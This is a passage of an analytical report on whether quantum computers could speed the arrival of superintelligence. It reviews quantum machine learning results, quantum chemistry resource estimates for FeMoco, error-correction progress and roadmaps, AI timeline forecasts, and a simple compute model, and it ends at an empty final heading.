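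The Google team chose hidden angles for a quantum circuit and used the circuit to define a random process that turns one string of bits into another. The more 0s the input contains, the harder it is for a classical computer to generate the output. The training data included outputs for many inputs, some of them easy, and a classical computer could recover the angles from these. A 68-qubit chip then generated outputs for the hardest input, all 0s. Transformers and decision trees trained on the same data did well on small versions of the task but fell behind on larger ones.

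The chip used a mathematical shortcut to reproduce a model with 816 qubits and few layers. Huang and colleagues didn't expect that model to be beyond classical computers. They inferred the result for harder cases from an earlier 67-qubit experiment with random circuits, which corresponds to 34,304 qubits by the same shortcut. They estimated that a quantum computer could produce in seconds the roughly one million samples needed for training.

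It is a real advance, because many researchers had doubted that anyone could efficiently train models whose output is this hard to simulate. But the data came from the same kind of circuit as the quantum model, so that model only had to find the right angles, while the transformers had to learn the whole process. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that finding practical data suited to such models and extending the models to ordinary numbers are still open problems.

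### Quantum annealers and language models

Some companies already sell quantum hardware for machine learning. Quantum annealers, made mainly by D-Wave, have thousands of qubits but don't run programs made of gates. The user sets the strengths of the connections between qubits, and the machine slowly changes the conditions so that the qubits settle into a low-energy arrangement. That arrangement can represent a good solution to an optimisation problem or a sample for training a Boltzmann machine.

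In 2017 Alex Mott and colleagues used a D-Wave machine to help pick out signs of the Higgs boson in simulated collider data. It performed about as well as the methods physicists normally used, and somewhat better with little training data. But simulated annealing on an ordinary computer gave similar results, so the benefit seems to have come from how they set up the problem.

D-Wave made a bolder claim in March 2025, when it announced a drug-discovery project with Japan Tobacco. The companies said that using a physical annealer to help train a language model for molecules produced more drug-like candidates than classical training. To show that the annealer caused the improvement, they would need to replace its samples with ones from a strong classical method, as Mott and colleagues did.

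Other companies have added quantum circuits to existing language models. In 2025, researchers at IonQ attached one to a sentence transformer, a fairly small model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained the combination to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Using simulated circuits, they reported accuracy up to 3.14% higher than classical models of similar size. That was the best result among many settings, so the selection effect Bowles and colleagues described could explain some of it. Sorting sentences into two groups is also much easier than writing them.

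In April 2025, Chinese media reported that the Chinese company Origin Quantum had used its 72-qubit quantum computer to fine-tune (further train) an already trained language model with a billion parameters. The company reported that training performance improved by 8.4% with 76% fewer parameters.

The 76% reduction applies only to a small add-on that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. If a model has seven billion weights and the add-on has ten million, cutting the add-on by 76% removes 7.6 million weights, or about 0.1% of the total. The computer still has to run all seven billion original weights for every token, and someone must already have pretrained them on ordinary chips.

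## Look for indirect help through simulated chemistry and materials

Quantum computers are much better suited to simulating molecules than to neural networks. Engineers could use better simulations to design materials for chips and power supplies, and AI developers could use the simulation results as training data.

### Why simulation is a good fit

An electron's spin has two states, so one qubit can represent it. Suppose 50 spins sit in a row and each interacts with its neighbours. Describing them classically can take 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵, but a quantum computer can hold the same state in 50 qubits. To simulate a small step in time, it applies roughly one gate to each of the 49 neighbouring pairs. A classical computer that tracks every amplitude has to update about 10¹⁵ numbers for each of those gates.

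Simulation also avoids the input and output problems that spoil most quantum machine learning, because a short formula describes the interactions and the user usually wants only a summary, such as an energy. Researchers are unlikely to find a classical algorithm that removes the speedup in general. A quantum computer is itself a quantum system, so a classical method that could quickly simulate every quantum system could also run Shor's algorithm quickly.

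Many real systems are much easier than the worst case, though. Weakly entangled particles can be described with far fewer than 2ⁿ numbers. Chemists also tend to ask a different question, which is what a molecule's lowest possible energy is (its ground-state energy). For arbitrary systems, this problem is QMA-hard, the quantum counterpart of NP-hard, and *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in chemistry, points out that this limits quantum computers too. There is good evidence that quantum computers offer an exponential speedup for simulating how a system changes over time, but only weak evidence that they do for finding the ground states of typical molecules.

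### What one energy costs

Differences in energy determine which reactions happen and how fast. Chemists aim to calculate these differences to within about 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold.

The standard quantum method is phase estimation:

1. Chemists choose the orbitals (the states an electron can occupy) that matter most and give each one two qubits, one for an electron of each spin.
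2. A classical computer finds a rough version of the ground state, and the quantum computer prepares it.
3. The quantum computer repeatedly applies an operation that turns the phase of each energy level at a rate set by its energy, much as HHL does with eigenvectors.
4. It measures how far the phase has turned, which gives the energy.

The rough state is a mixture of energy levels, and the measurement returns one of them. If the rough state's squared overlap with the true ground state is p, the method needs about 1/p runs to find the ground-state energy.

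The usual test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers work with simplified models of 54 or 76 orbitals. The larger model has about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to place its 113 electrons with the right total spin.

*Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the larger model needs 1,459 logical qubits and about a billion Toffoli gates, and that the smaller needs 1,137 logical qubits and 341 million gates. The first estimate for the smaller model, in 2017, was 50 trillion gates, so better algorithms have reduced the number of gates by a factor of about 150,000.

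The number of physical qubits depends on the error correction. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) converts the billion-gate estimate into 4.37 million physical qubits and 8.7 hours. In *A Denser Planar Surface Code*, Low, Huggins and colleagues (2026) used a more compact surface code to reduce the count for the smaller model to 89,000 qubits. With more qubits, the calculation would take about an hour. Both papers assume that one physical gate in a thousand fails and that a round of error correction takes a microsecond. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimated that either model would need fewer than 8,000 qubits. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits in which bit flips are very rare, so the code mainly has to correct the other kind of error.

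| Design | Orbitals | Physical qubits | Time for one run |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Standard surface code | 76 | 4.4 million | 8.7 hours |
| Compact surface code | 54 | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| Compact surface code | 54 | 200,000 | under a day |
| Compact surface code | 54 | 89,000 | under a month |
| Cat qubits | 54 | 6,808 | 23.6 hours |
| Cat qubits | 76 | 7,462 | 3.3 days |

The cat-qubit figures come from Alice & Bob, a company that makes cat qubits, and are based on an assumed bit-flip rate of about 10⁻¹⁶. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹, the smaller model would need about 12,000 qubits.

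Each run gives one energy for one arrangement of the atoms. According to *Position*, real applications need energies for millions of arrangements. At 1.1 hours per run, a million runs would take one machine 125 years.

### FeMoco on classical computers

For years, researchers cited FeMoco as a molecule that classical computers couldn't simulate accurately. In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues used classical computers to estimate the energy of the 76-orbital FeMoco model, with an uncertainty of about 1.25 kcal/mol (*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*).

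They realised that the main difficulty was choosing between many fairly simple states. They began with 78,750 guesses at how the electrons arrange themselves, filtered them with quick calculations, and used two more demanding methods only on the best few. One method, coupled cluster, starts from a single arrangement and adds corrections for two, three or four electrons moving together. The other, DMRG, stores only a limited amount of entanglement and becomes more accurate as the limit rises. Neither could reach the exact answer, but extrapolating from each gave energies within 0.6 kcal/mol of each other.

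No theory guarantees these extrapolations. Zhai and colleagues estimated that the Frontier supercomputer, if used perfectly, could do the DMRG part in 46 seconds. Reaching the same accuracy without extrapolation would take Frontier about 23 hours, compared with 8.6 hours in an estimate for a quantum computer. Kroell and colleagues therefore treat FeMoco as a way to compare quantum designs rather than as a demonstration of quantum advantage.

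Classical computers are cheaper in most of the other standard cases. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compared quantum and classical costs for seven difficult systems. It assumed that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would rent for $7,000 an hour, which is what Amazon charges to reserve a machine with 36 qubits. Classical computing was still cheaper for six of the seven. For FeMoco, a quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how the classical cost is extrapolated. For a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals, the break-even price was about 11 cents an hour, so a large molecule isn't necessarily hard to simulate classically.

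Some other compounds whose quantum behavior looks hard to simulate have turned out to be manageable on classical computers. In *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry*, Genin and colleagues (2025) ran an algorithm designed for quantum computers on classical processors and found that such processors can handle simulations of light-emitting iridium and platinum compounds of up to about 200 logical qubits.

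*Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) predicts that quantum computers will overtake the most accurate classical methods during the 2030s. But under its main assumptions, they never overtake density functional theory (DFT), the fast approximate method that researchers use for most materials. The advantage should come first in exact calculations, which are rare in industry. As of 2024, the largest exact calculation ever done was for propane, a small molecule.

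### From a computed material to a data centre

Better materials could give AI companies faster transistors, denser memory or cheaper electricity. Getting from a calculation to a working data centre takes several stages:

1. Researchers calculate the properties of candidate materials and choose the most promising.
2. A laboratory makes a sample and checks that it is stable and behaves as predicted.
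3. Engineers build a transistor, memory cell or solar cell from it and test how it fails.
4. A manufacturer finds a way to produce it reliably, at a reasonable price and without damaging the other materials in the device.
5. Designers adapt their products to it, and factories install new equipment.
6. Data centres buy the products, install them and connect them to power.

Quantum computers would mainly speed up the first stage. They could also help explain failures in the third and fourth, but many of those failures come from dirt, heat and uneven layers, which a precise energy calculation for a perfect crystal leaves out.

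The insulator inside transistors shows how long the later stages take. By the early 2000s, chipmakers had thinned the traditional layer of silicon dioxide to about 1.2 nanometres, or roughly five atoms, and electrons were tunnelling through it. Hafnium oxide works in a thicker layer that leaks less, and chipmakers were already studying such replacements in the 1990s. Intel announced in November 2003 that it had a working combination of a new insulator and metal gates, and began selling chips with hafnium-based insulators in November 2007. Going from the announcement to sales took four years, even though Intel already had the factories and customers, and the whole effort took about a decade.

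Hafnium oxide was already a known insulator. Engineers spent much of their effort making it compatible with the rest of the transistor, because it performed badly with the silicon gates then in use. Even if a quantum computer had picked it out of a list in 1995, they would still have had to do that work.

Energy materials can take even longer. Japanese researchers reported the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, and Oxford PV shipped its first commercial panels using the material in 2024.

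Suppose a similar project takes ten years, two of them spent choosing the material. Instant, perfect calculations would save those two years. Quantum computers could help more by finding a material that nobody would otherwise have found, but the other eight years of work would still follow. If AI companies were already doubling their computing power every six months by buying more chips, a material that doubled the speed of every chip would put them about six months ahead.

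It is also unclear whether chipmakers need the molecules that are hardest for classical computers to simulate. Koh and colleagues compared iron-sulphur clusters, an enzyme and catalysts, which matter for fertiliser, drugs and carbon capture but are not chip materials.

### Training data from quantum computers

Data could reach AI developers much sooner than a new material, because nobody has to build a factory first. Developers would most likely use it to train machine-learned interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions, far faster than a full quantum calculation can. Most of these models are now trained on DFT results, so they reproduce DFT's errors.

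*Position* proposes that quantum computers calculate a limited number of very accurate energies and that machine learning models generalise from them. A quantum computer that takes 1.1 hours per energy would produce about 8,000 a year, whereas Meta's OMol25 dataset, released in 2025, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations. Still, a model that has already learned general chemistry from DFT data might need only a few accurate energies to correct it where DFT fails.

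Researchers have begun to test this with existing hardware. *From sparse quantum-computing data to atomistic simulation with universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) describes refining broadly trained potentials with a small amount of quantum-computing data, and argues that quantum computers could become a valuable source of accurate training data.

Current quantum computers can't run long phase-estimation programs, so researchers often use them to suggest which arrangements of electrons matter, then calculate the energy from those arrangements on a classical computer. In *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026), a transformer called QiankunNet learned from such suggestions, removed noise and filled in missing arrangements. The combination reached chemical accuracy on strongly correlated molecules, including systems that QiankunNet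 couldn't handle from a random start.

Beating a random start doesn't show that the quantum computer was necessary, because classical programs can also suggest good arrangements. Koh and colleagues cite a FeMoco calculation that combined QiankunNet with a classical Monte Carlo method and ran for 1.75 hours on 1,280 supercomputer nodes. To show that quantum data helps, researchers would have to compare it with the best classical data they could get for the same money.

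The case for a large benefit still rests on future machines. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) recommends using quantum results as training data but stresses that the resource figures are estimates, not completed calculations. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) suggests, under a heading that calls such contributions speculative, that chemistry data may be quantum computing's earliest real contribution to AI. It also expects the data to spread eventually to other areas of AI. It is hard to see how at present, because accurate energies would improve a model of catalysts but wouldn't teach a language model to write software or plan experiments that don't involve molecules.

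### Hassabis's conjecture

Machine learning may make most of this data unnecessary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He reasons that natural systems have survived some kind of selection, whether biological evolution or billions of years of erosion, which leaves structure that a learning system can find. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, without calculating the quantum state of every electron.

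Hassabis's conjecture can't sensibly cover every physical system, since a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm is itself a physical system. But materials scientists only need to predict the stable materials that can exist in a factory or a chip, and he could be right about nearly all of those.

Recent results on FeMoco support him up to a point. *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) used a neural network to represent the electrons directly and trained it to lower the calculated energy. With about 0.8 to 1.6 million parameters, the network reached lower energies than large DMRG calculations with more than a billion parameters. A lower energy is more accurate here because the method's exact energy can't fall below that of the true ground state. But Zhai and colleagues note that one earlier set of DMRG calculations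 was still about 63 kcal/mol too high, so a network can beat DMRG and still be far from chemical accuracy.

Classical learning is most likely to fail where electrons are strongly correlated. In most molecules, one arrangement of electrons dominates and the rest are small corrections. In a strongly correlated molecule, many arrangements matter at once, and methods that use little computing power often disagree about which state has the lowest energy. Predictions for FeMoco, for instance, depend heavily on which version of DFT a researcher chooses.

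A classical calculation on such a molecule can also look finished when it is wrong. Koh and colleagues rechecked published DMRG energies for P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, and found a state 20 kcal/mol lower. The energy in the published calculation had almost stopped changing, but the state was wrong. A model trained on that result would have reproduced the error. The same mistake could ruin a quantum calculation. A starting state taken from the wrong solution had a squared overlap below 10⁻¹⁰ with the better one, so phase estimation would need more than ten billion runs to find the lower energy.

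But Koh and colleagues found the mistake with another classical method, and DMRG gave the same result once they started it from a better point. They failed to reach their accuracy target directly for four of their seven systems, including FeMoco, so strong correlation still causes trouble, but this doesn't show that only a quantum computer can solve these systems. Simulating how electrons move over time is a more promising use of quantum computers, because entanglement grows as the simulation runs and makes classical approximations less accurate.

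### Before and after superintelligence

The materials route would bring superintelligence sooner only if superintelligence were still many years away when quantum computers began producing useful results. If it followed the hafnium timetable, a material that a quantum computer identified in 2032 would reach data centres around 2040. Automated laboratories could shorten that delay, but if AI systems could do ten years of materials and process engineering in one year, they would already be speeding up much of AI development without quantum computers.

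The training-data route could produce results within months of a suitable machine's arrival, but it mainly improves models of molecules. To affect general AI, those models would usually have to lead to better hardware, which would face the same factory delays. Either route would therefore probably bring superintelligence only slightly sooner. The main exception would be if a shortage of chips or power were delaying superintelligence for a long time and a new material relieved that shortage.

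A superintelligence could use a quantum computer better than we can. It could work out which few thousand energies were worth calculating, train its own models on them, and run the experiments that followed. That might lead to better catalysts, batteries or superconductors, and so shorten the time between superintelligence and a singularity. The benefit would be smaller if Hassabis is right that classical learning can handle most useful materials, because a superintelligence could then design those on ordinary chips and would need a quantum computer only for the remaining strongly correlated ones.

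## Compare the dates of useful quantum machines and of superintelligence

A quantum computer can bring superintelligence sooner only if it becomes useful before superintelligence would arrive anyway. The time between those two dates is the gap R from the first section. The leading makers promise their first fault-tolerant machines for 2029. Some forecasters expect AI to do its own research before then, while others put human-level AI around 2050, so R could be from zero to about twenty years.

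### What the best quantum computers can do

*Making quantum error correction work* (Newman and Satzinger, 2024) says that most applications need billions or even trillions of reliable operations, but that physical qubits fail about once in a thousand operations. A program of a billion operations will usually go wrong unless fewer than about one in a billion operations fail. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) sets an easier target of one failure per million to 100 million logical operations for the first valuable calculations.

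Quantinuum has come closest in storing a logical qubit. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports protecting one with codes of three sizes on the company's Helios machine, which has 98 trapped barium ions.

| Physical qubits per logical qubit, including helpers | Logical errors per million rounds |
| :---: | :---: |
| 13 | 550 |
| 37 | 38 |
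| 73 | 5 |

Errors fell about twelvefold at each step. Extra qubits also bring extra errors, so a larger code helps only when the hardware is good enough. Helios is well past that point. The last figure comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could be nearly twice as high.

These logical qubits only had to hold their state. When Lavasani and colleagues ran gates on two logical qubits, about one gate in 14,000 failed. They used the middle-sized code because two logical qubits in the largest code would have needed more ions than Helios has. In The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), the physicist Steven Flammia, who wasn't involved, calls the work impressive but says it remains to be seen whether errors stay this rare in more complex operations.

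Superconducting chips make more errors but are much faster. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) reports 772 errors per million rounds on Google's 105-qubit Willow chip. A round takes about a microsecond on such a chip. It seems to take a few milliseconds on Helios, since Lavasani and colleagues describe software that needs a few hundred microseconds per round as ten times faster than the machine. If a round takes three milliseconds on Helios, a billion rounds take five weeks there, compared with 17 minutes on a superconducting chip.

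Gates on superconducting logical qubits are at an earlier stage. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, built several such gates from start to finish on a 107-qubit chip without discarding any runs. Their two-qubit gate had an average fidelity of 64%. That figure includes errors in preparing and measuring the qubits, but a program still couldn't use many such gates in a row.

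All the logical gates so far were Clifford gates, a limited set that includes the Hadamard gate. A classical computer can efficiently simulate any program made only of Clifford gates, so a program it can't efficiently simulate must also use another kind, such as the T gate or the Toffoli gate. These gates use up specially prepared "magic states". *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, 2025) reports making magic states on Willow with an error of about one in 10,000, some 40 times lower than without the paper's method, by keeping only the 8% of attempts that passed every check. The paper estimates that some quantum simulations need an error between one in a million and one in 100 million, and that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key needs an error of about one in ten billion.

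IBM has run one of the largest programs on logical qubits. In July, IBM (2026) announced that it and researchers at the University of Chicago had applied 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates to 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. Logical errors were ten times rarer than physical ones. The program has no known use in AI; it is a variant of the random-circuit task Google used for its supremacy claims, redesigned so that operators can detect errors during the run.

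Companies that use neutral atoms, held in place with lasers, have also reported many logical qubits with little protection against errors. Atom Computing and Microsoft entangled 24 in 2024, as Live Science's *New quantum computing milestone smashes entanglement world record* reported. Infleqtion reached 30 in September 2026 with only 80 physical qubits, according to Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026). That is fewer than three atoms per logical qubit, which gives far less protection than the 73 ions in Quantinuum's best code. But neutral atoms may be easier to add in large numbers. In 2025, physicists at Caltech trapped an array of 6,100, without yet computing with all of them.

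A useful machine needs many logical qubits, very low error rates and long programs at the same time. IBM's experiment had many logical qubits, and Quantinuum's came close to very low error rates. Thomas Wong of Creighton University, also quoted by The Vanguard USA, thinks known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits. Quantinuum's Helios can hold one logical qubit of its best quality.

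### What the makers promise, and how earlier promises turned out

IBM has the most detailed schedule. In its 2025 roadmap, described in Techzine's *IBM bouwt eerste fouttolerante quantumcomputer Starling*, IBM plans a machine called Starling for 2029 and then a larger one, Blue Jay. Quantinuum (2026) expects its fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, to be available by 2029. The US Department of Energy is running a contest worth up to $215 million with an earlier deadline, according to OKdiario's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*.

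| | Logical qubits | Operations |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| IBM's experiment, July 2026 | 70 | 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates |
| Energy Department target, end of 2028 | 100 | 100,000 |
| IBM Starling, 2029 | 200 | 100 million |
| IBM Blue Jay, after Starling | 2,000 | 1 billion |

The Energy Department's target is about 230 times what IBM has done so far, counting only "hard" operations. OKdiario puts IBM's record at 438 of these, while IBM's own announcement gives 468 T gates, and OKdiario notes that nobody has defined "hard" operations precisely. Starling would then need roughly another thousandfold increase within a year. That schedule is very ambitious but not absurd, since error rates fall exponentially as error-correcting codes grow.

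IBM has met some of its smaller targets. When it introduced the Nighthawk chip in 2025, it said the design would reach 7,500 operations by the end of 2026. According to Infobae's *Qué es Quantum Nighthawk y cómo logra ser la primera computadora cuántica* (2026), Nighthawk now runs more than 7,500 on 120 physical qubits. (The article's headline wrongly calls it the first fault-tolerant quantum computer.) IBM originally planned to pass 1,000 physical qubits in 2027 by connecting nine Nighthawks, as Bug's *IBM-ov Starling* reported. It now plans to connect two larger chips that year instead.

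Kookaburra is a better test of the schedule. It is supposed to be IBM's first chip to both store and process error-corrected information, and the roadmap planned it for 2026. In an October 2026 statement, IBM said that Starling was on course and cited tests of hardware components and faster error correction software, but did not mention Kookaburra.

Google's 2023 target looks out of reach. The company hoped to have a million physical qubits and 1,000 logical ones by the end of the decade, according to Interesting Engineering's *Google's quantum computer reduces error rates, hits new 'milestone'*. Google would have to double Willow's 105 qubits every three or four months to reach a million by the end of 2030, and its last doubling took five years. Error rates have improved much faster. The best logical qubit in 2023 had an error rate of about 2.9%, and Willow's is 38 times lower. A useful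 machine may also need far fewer than a million qubits, as the chemistry estimates in the previous section show. Google gave no date for a commercial machine when it published its magic-state experiment in *Science* this October, according to Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026).

Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with errors of one in a trillion. We estimate that getting there from five errors in a million would take about six more twelvefold reductions. A colour code large enough to achieve this has 271 data qubits, so 100 logical qubits would need 27,100. The projection therefore seems to leave out the helper qubits that perform the checks, which would nearly double the total unless logical qubits share them. It also assumes that errors keep falling twelvefold at code sizes nobody has tested, in a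 machine hundreds of times larger than Helios.

### Independent forecasts

Outside forecasters used to expect useful quantum machines to take much longer. In an undated report for philanthropists, Jaime Sevilla quoted John Preskill's 2019 remark that 30 years was "not an unrealistic timescale" for general applications.

In their 2020 paper *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and the physicist C. Jess Riedel tried to replace such guesses with a forecast based on past progress. They combined the qubit count and error rate of existing machines into one index and extrapolated its growth. Even assuming that exponential progress would continue, which they considered generally optimistic, they gave less than a 5% chance that a superconducting machine would demonstrate fault-tolerant computation before 2026, and less than a 5% chance that any quantum computer could break a 2,048-bit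 key before 2039.

The first forecast has held up well. Google's logical qubits before 2026 were mainly memories, and Lin and colleagues published their set of logical gates in July 2026. The second forecast may prove too cautious because it used the resource estimates of the time, when the standard figure was 20 million qubits. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google reduced that figure to less than a million through improvements to the algorithm and the error correction, which can't be predicted from hardware trends.

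Recent opinion is more optimistic. In November 2025 Scott Aaronson called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election, though he later explained that factoring 15 would count. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who wasn't involved in the Helios work, said in Quantinuum's announcement that a scaled-up version of Helios could become useful with fewer than a million physical qubits. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is investigating whether anyone can build a machine by 2033 whose computations are worth more than they cost. In October 2026 it moved IBM's design to a third stage, in which outside experts test the hardware. This shows that DARPA takes the 2033 date seriously, but it doesn't amount to a prediction of success.

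I will use 2033 as the date of the first quantum machine that is useful for at least one purpose, with 2029 as the optimistic case. A machine that helps AI could take much longer, if anyone ever builds one.

### What the AI forecasts refer to

The best-known AI forecasts span more than twenty years, partly because they are about different things.

| Source | Date | What the date refers to |
| :--- | :---: | :--- |
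| OpenAI | March 2028 | A system that does AI research by itself |
| Metaculus, easier question | August 2028 | One system that passes several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game |
| AI Futures Project | about 2028 to 2032 | AI that can do all of an AI company's programming |
| Metaculus, harder question | October 2032 | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car |
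| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical job |

OpenAI's date is a target, which the company repeated in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. An automated researcher could start an intelligence explosion, but OpenAI could meet the target with a system that is much worse than its best scientists at choosing what to study.

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' predictions, and the forecasts here are from July 2026. Each question needs precise conditions so that someone can settle it, and one question includes assembling a model car. A system could pass every test and still fall far short of superintelligence. It could also be superhuman at research but fail the model car test because it lacked good robot hands.

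The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In updates over the past year, its lead forecasters gave median dates for automated programming that ranged from roughly 2028 to the early 2030s, and they expected superintelligence later.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050. The panel's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047. The survey's definition of human-level AI comes closest to superintelligence because the AI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in each job. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating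 progress.

None of these dates is simply a date for superintelligence, so I will use an early case of 2030 and a late case of 2050. Superintelligence could follow by 2030 if an automated researcher arrives in 2028 and quickly improves itself.

### What is slowing AI down

AI companies are short of chips, particularly memory. Each AI processor needs stacks of fast memory beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and a new factory takes years to build. They shifted so much capacity to AI that ordinary memory became scarce and expensive from late 2025. That December, Micron announced it would stop selling Crucial memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers.

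Electricity is also a problem. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 by 2030. Generating that much is possible, but a large AI data centre needs its power in one place, and connecting it to the grid can take longer than building it.

Quantum computers won't relieve either shortage soon. Their error correction also needs ordinary chips, so large quantum computers may compete with AI for some of the same hardware. IBM and Oak Ridge National Laboratory have installed a Nighthawk quantum system beside AMD graphics processors, partly to study this use of ordinary chips.

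Progress also depends on better training methods, good data, reliable long-term work and safety testing. Extra computing power helps with some of these because researchers can run more experiments, but they still need ideas and still have to check that a system is safe.

### How much time a speedup saves

Sevilla wrote that it was hard to forecast quantum computing's effect on AI without first knowing how much AI development would speed up with extra computing power of any kind. A simple model gives a rough estimate.

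Suppose superintelligence arrives when training compute reaches some threshold. If quantum computers do a fraction f of the work for free, all the ordinary chips can do the rest, and effective compute (what the same work would have needed without quantum help) rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). With f at 50%, it doubles. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the threshold arrives sooner by

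log(1/(1 − f)) / log(g) years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The other two columns show what happens if growth slows.

| Share of the work that becomes free | Fivefold growth a year | Twofold growth a year | 30% growth a year |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 5% | 12 days | 27 days | 10 weeks |
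| 20% | 7 weeks | 4 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 17 months | 3.3 years | 8.8 years |

At the current growth rate, quantum computers would have to do 80% of the work to save a year, the first section's minimum for "materially sooner". The savings are small because AI companies are adding computing power so quickly that a doubling, which would have been a huge gain in the 1990s, now saves about five months.

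The first section's formula gave larger savings because f there was a share of the remaining time, whereas here it is a share of the computation. The earlier formula suits a task that everyone has to wait for, while this one suits computing power that companies can increase in other ways.

Most of the model's assumptions favour quantum computers:

- The work becomes completely free. If quantum computers do half the work ten times more cheaply instead, the five months become four and a half.
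- Enough quantum computers exist from the first day to serve the whole industry. One machine in a laboratory would make almost no difference to a company with a million graphics chips.
- Compute is what decides the date. If research ideas or safety tests decide it, the saving could be close to zero.
- The money for quantum computers comes from somewhere else and not from the budget for ordinary chips.

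The model leaves out feedback. If slightly better AI makes researchers faster, the 12-day saving could grow before superintelligence arrives, but it would have to grow about thirtyfold to reach a year.

The value of f is probably well below 5%, because no known quantum method speeds up matrix multiplication or most AI searches at the sizes AI uses. That leaves specialised work, such as producing accurate chemistry data, which is a tiny share of what AI data centres do.

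### AI is already helping to build quantum computers

There is better evidence for the opposite effect, in which ordinary AI brings useful quantum computers sooner. Building a quantum computer involves many problems whose solutions can be scored clearly, for example by the number of errors, and machine learning is good at such problems.

One is keeping the machine calibrated. The settings that control the qubits drift, and operators usually have to stop the computation to correct them, which won't work for programs that run for days. Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind trained a reinforcement learning system to adjust more than a thousand settings, using errors the checks had already found as its training signal. When the researchers deliberately disturbed the settings, the system made Willow's logical error rate 3.5 times more stable. It also cut logical errors by another 20% after experts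 had tuned the chip as well as they could. It helped much more in the magic-state experiment, where it improved both the errors and the share of attempts kept by about a factor of ten.

*Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors* (Sivak and Klimov, 2026) reports that in simulations with tens of thousands of settings, the number of training rounds didn't grow with the size of the machine. That matters because a useful machine will have far too many settings for people to tune. But a 20% cut in errors is equivalent to only about a third of a step up in code size, since each step roughly halves the errors on Willow.

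Decoding is another candidate. A decoder uses the checks to work out which errors have occurred, and it has to keep up with the machine. Lavasani and colleagues compared two neural networks with two conventional programs on the same Helios data. Both networks and one of the conventional programs were fast enough for Helios. With the middle-sized code, the networks failed 37 and 29 times in 21,600 runs, while the conventional programs failed 17 and 18 times. Neural decoders may matter more for superconducting chips, where they have about a microsecond per round instead of a few milliseconds. Google used a neural decoder for its record on Willow.

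AI could save the most time by finding better quantum programs, because these can run on smaller machines. Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* describes work by researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra, a neutral-atom company. A language model wrote fault-tolerant quantum programs, an ordinary computer tested them, and the model used the results to improve them. On eight tasks, the combined requirement for qubits and running time fell by factors of about 4 to more than 9,100. One program that had needed about 190,000 qubits now needs fewer than 2,400. Infleqtion likewise credits an AI-assisted discovery with halving the number of physical gates in one of its logical operations.

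The figure of 9,100 depends on how good the earlier program was, and some of the reference designs may have had little attention from experts. Researchers had reduced the resources needed for the FeMoco chemistry calculation by a factor of about 150,000 over eight years, so well-studied problems may have less room for improvement. AI-designed programs also need hardware. An AI can propose a better refrigerator or ion trap in an afternoon, but someone has to build it, cool it down and troubleshoot it. IBM reported in August 2026 that two of its new cooling modules took almost five days to reach the temperature of liquid helium.

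### Ordinary AI first, quantum AI second

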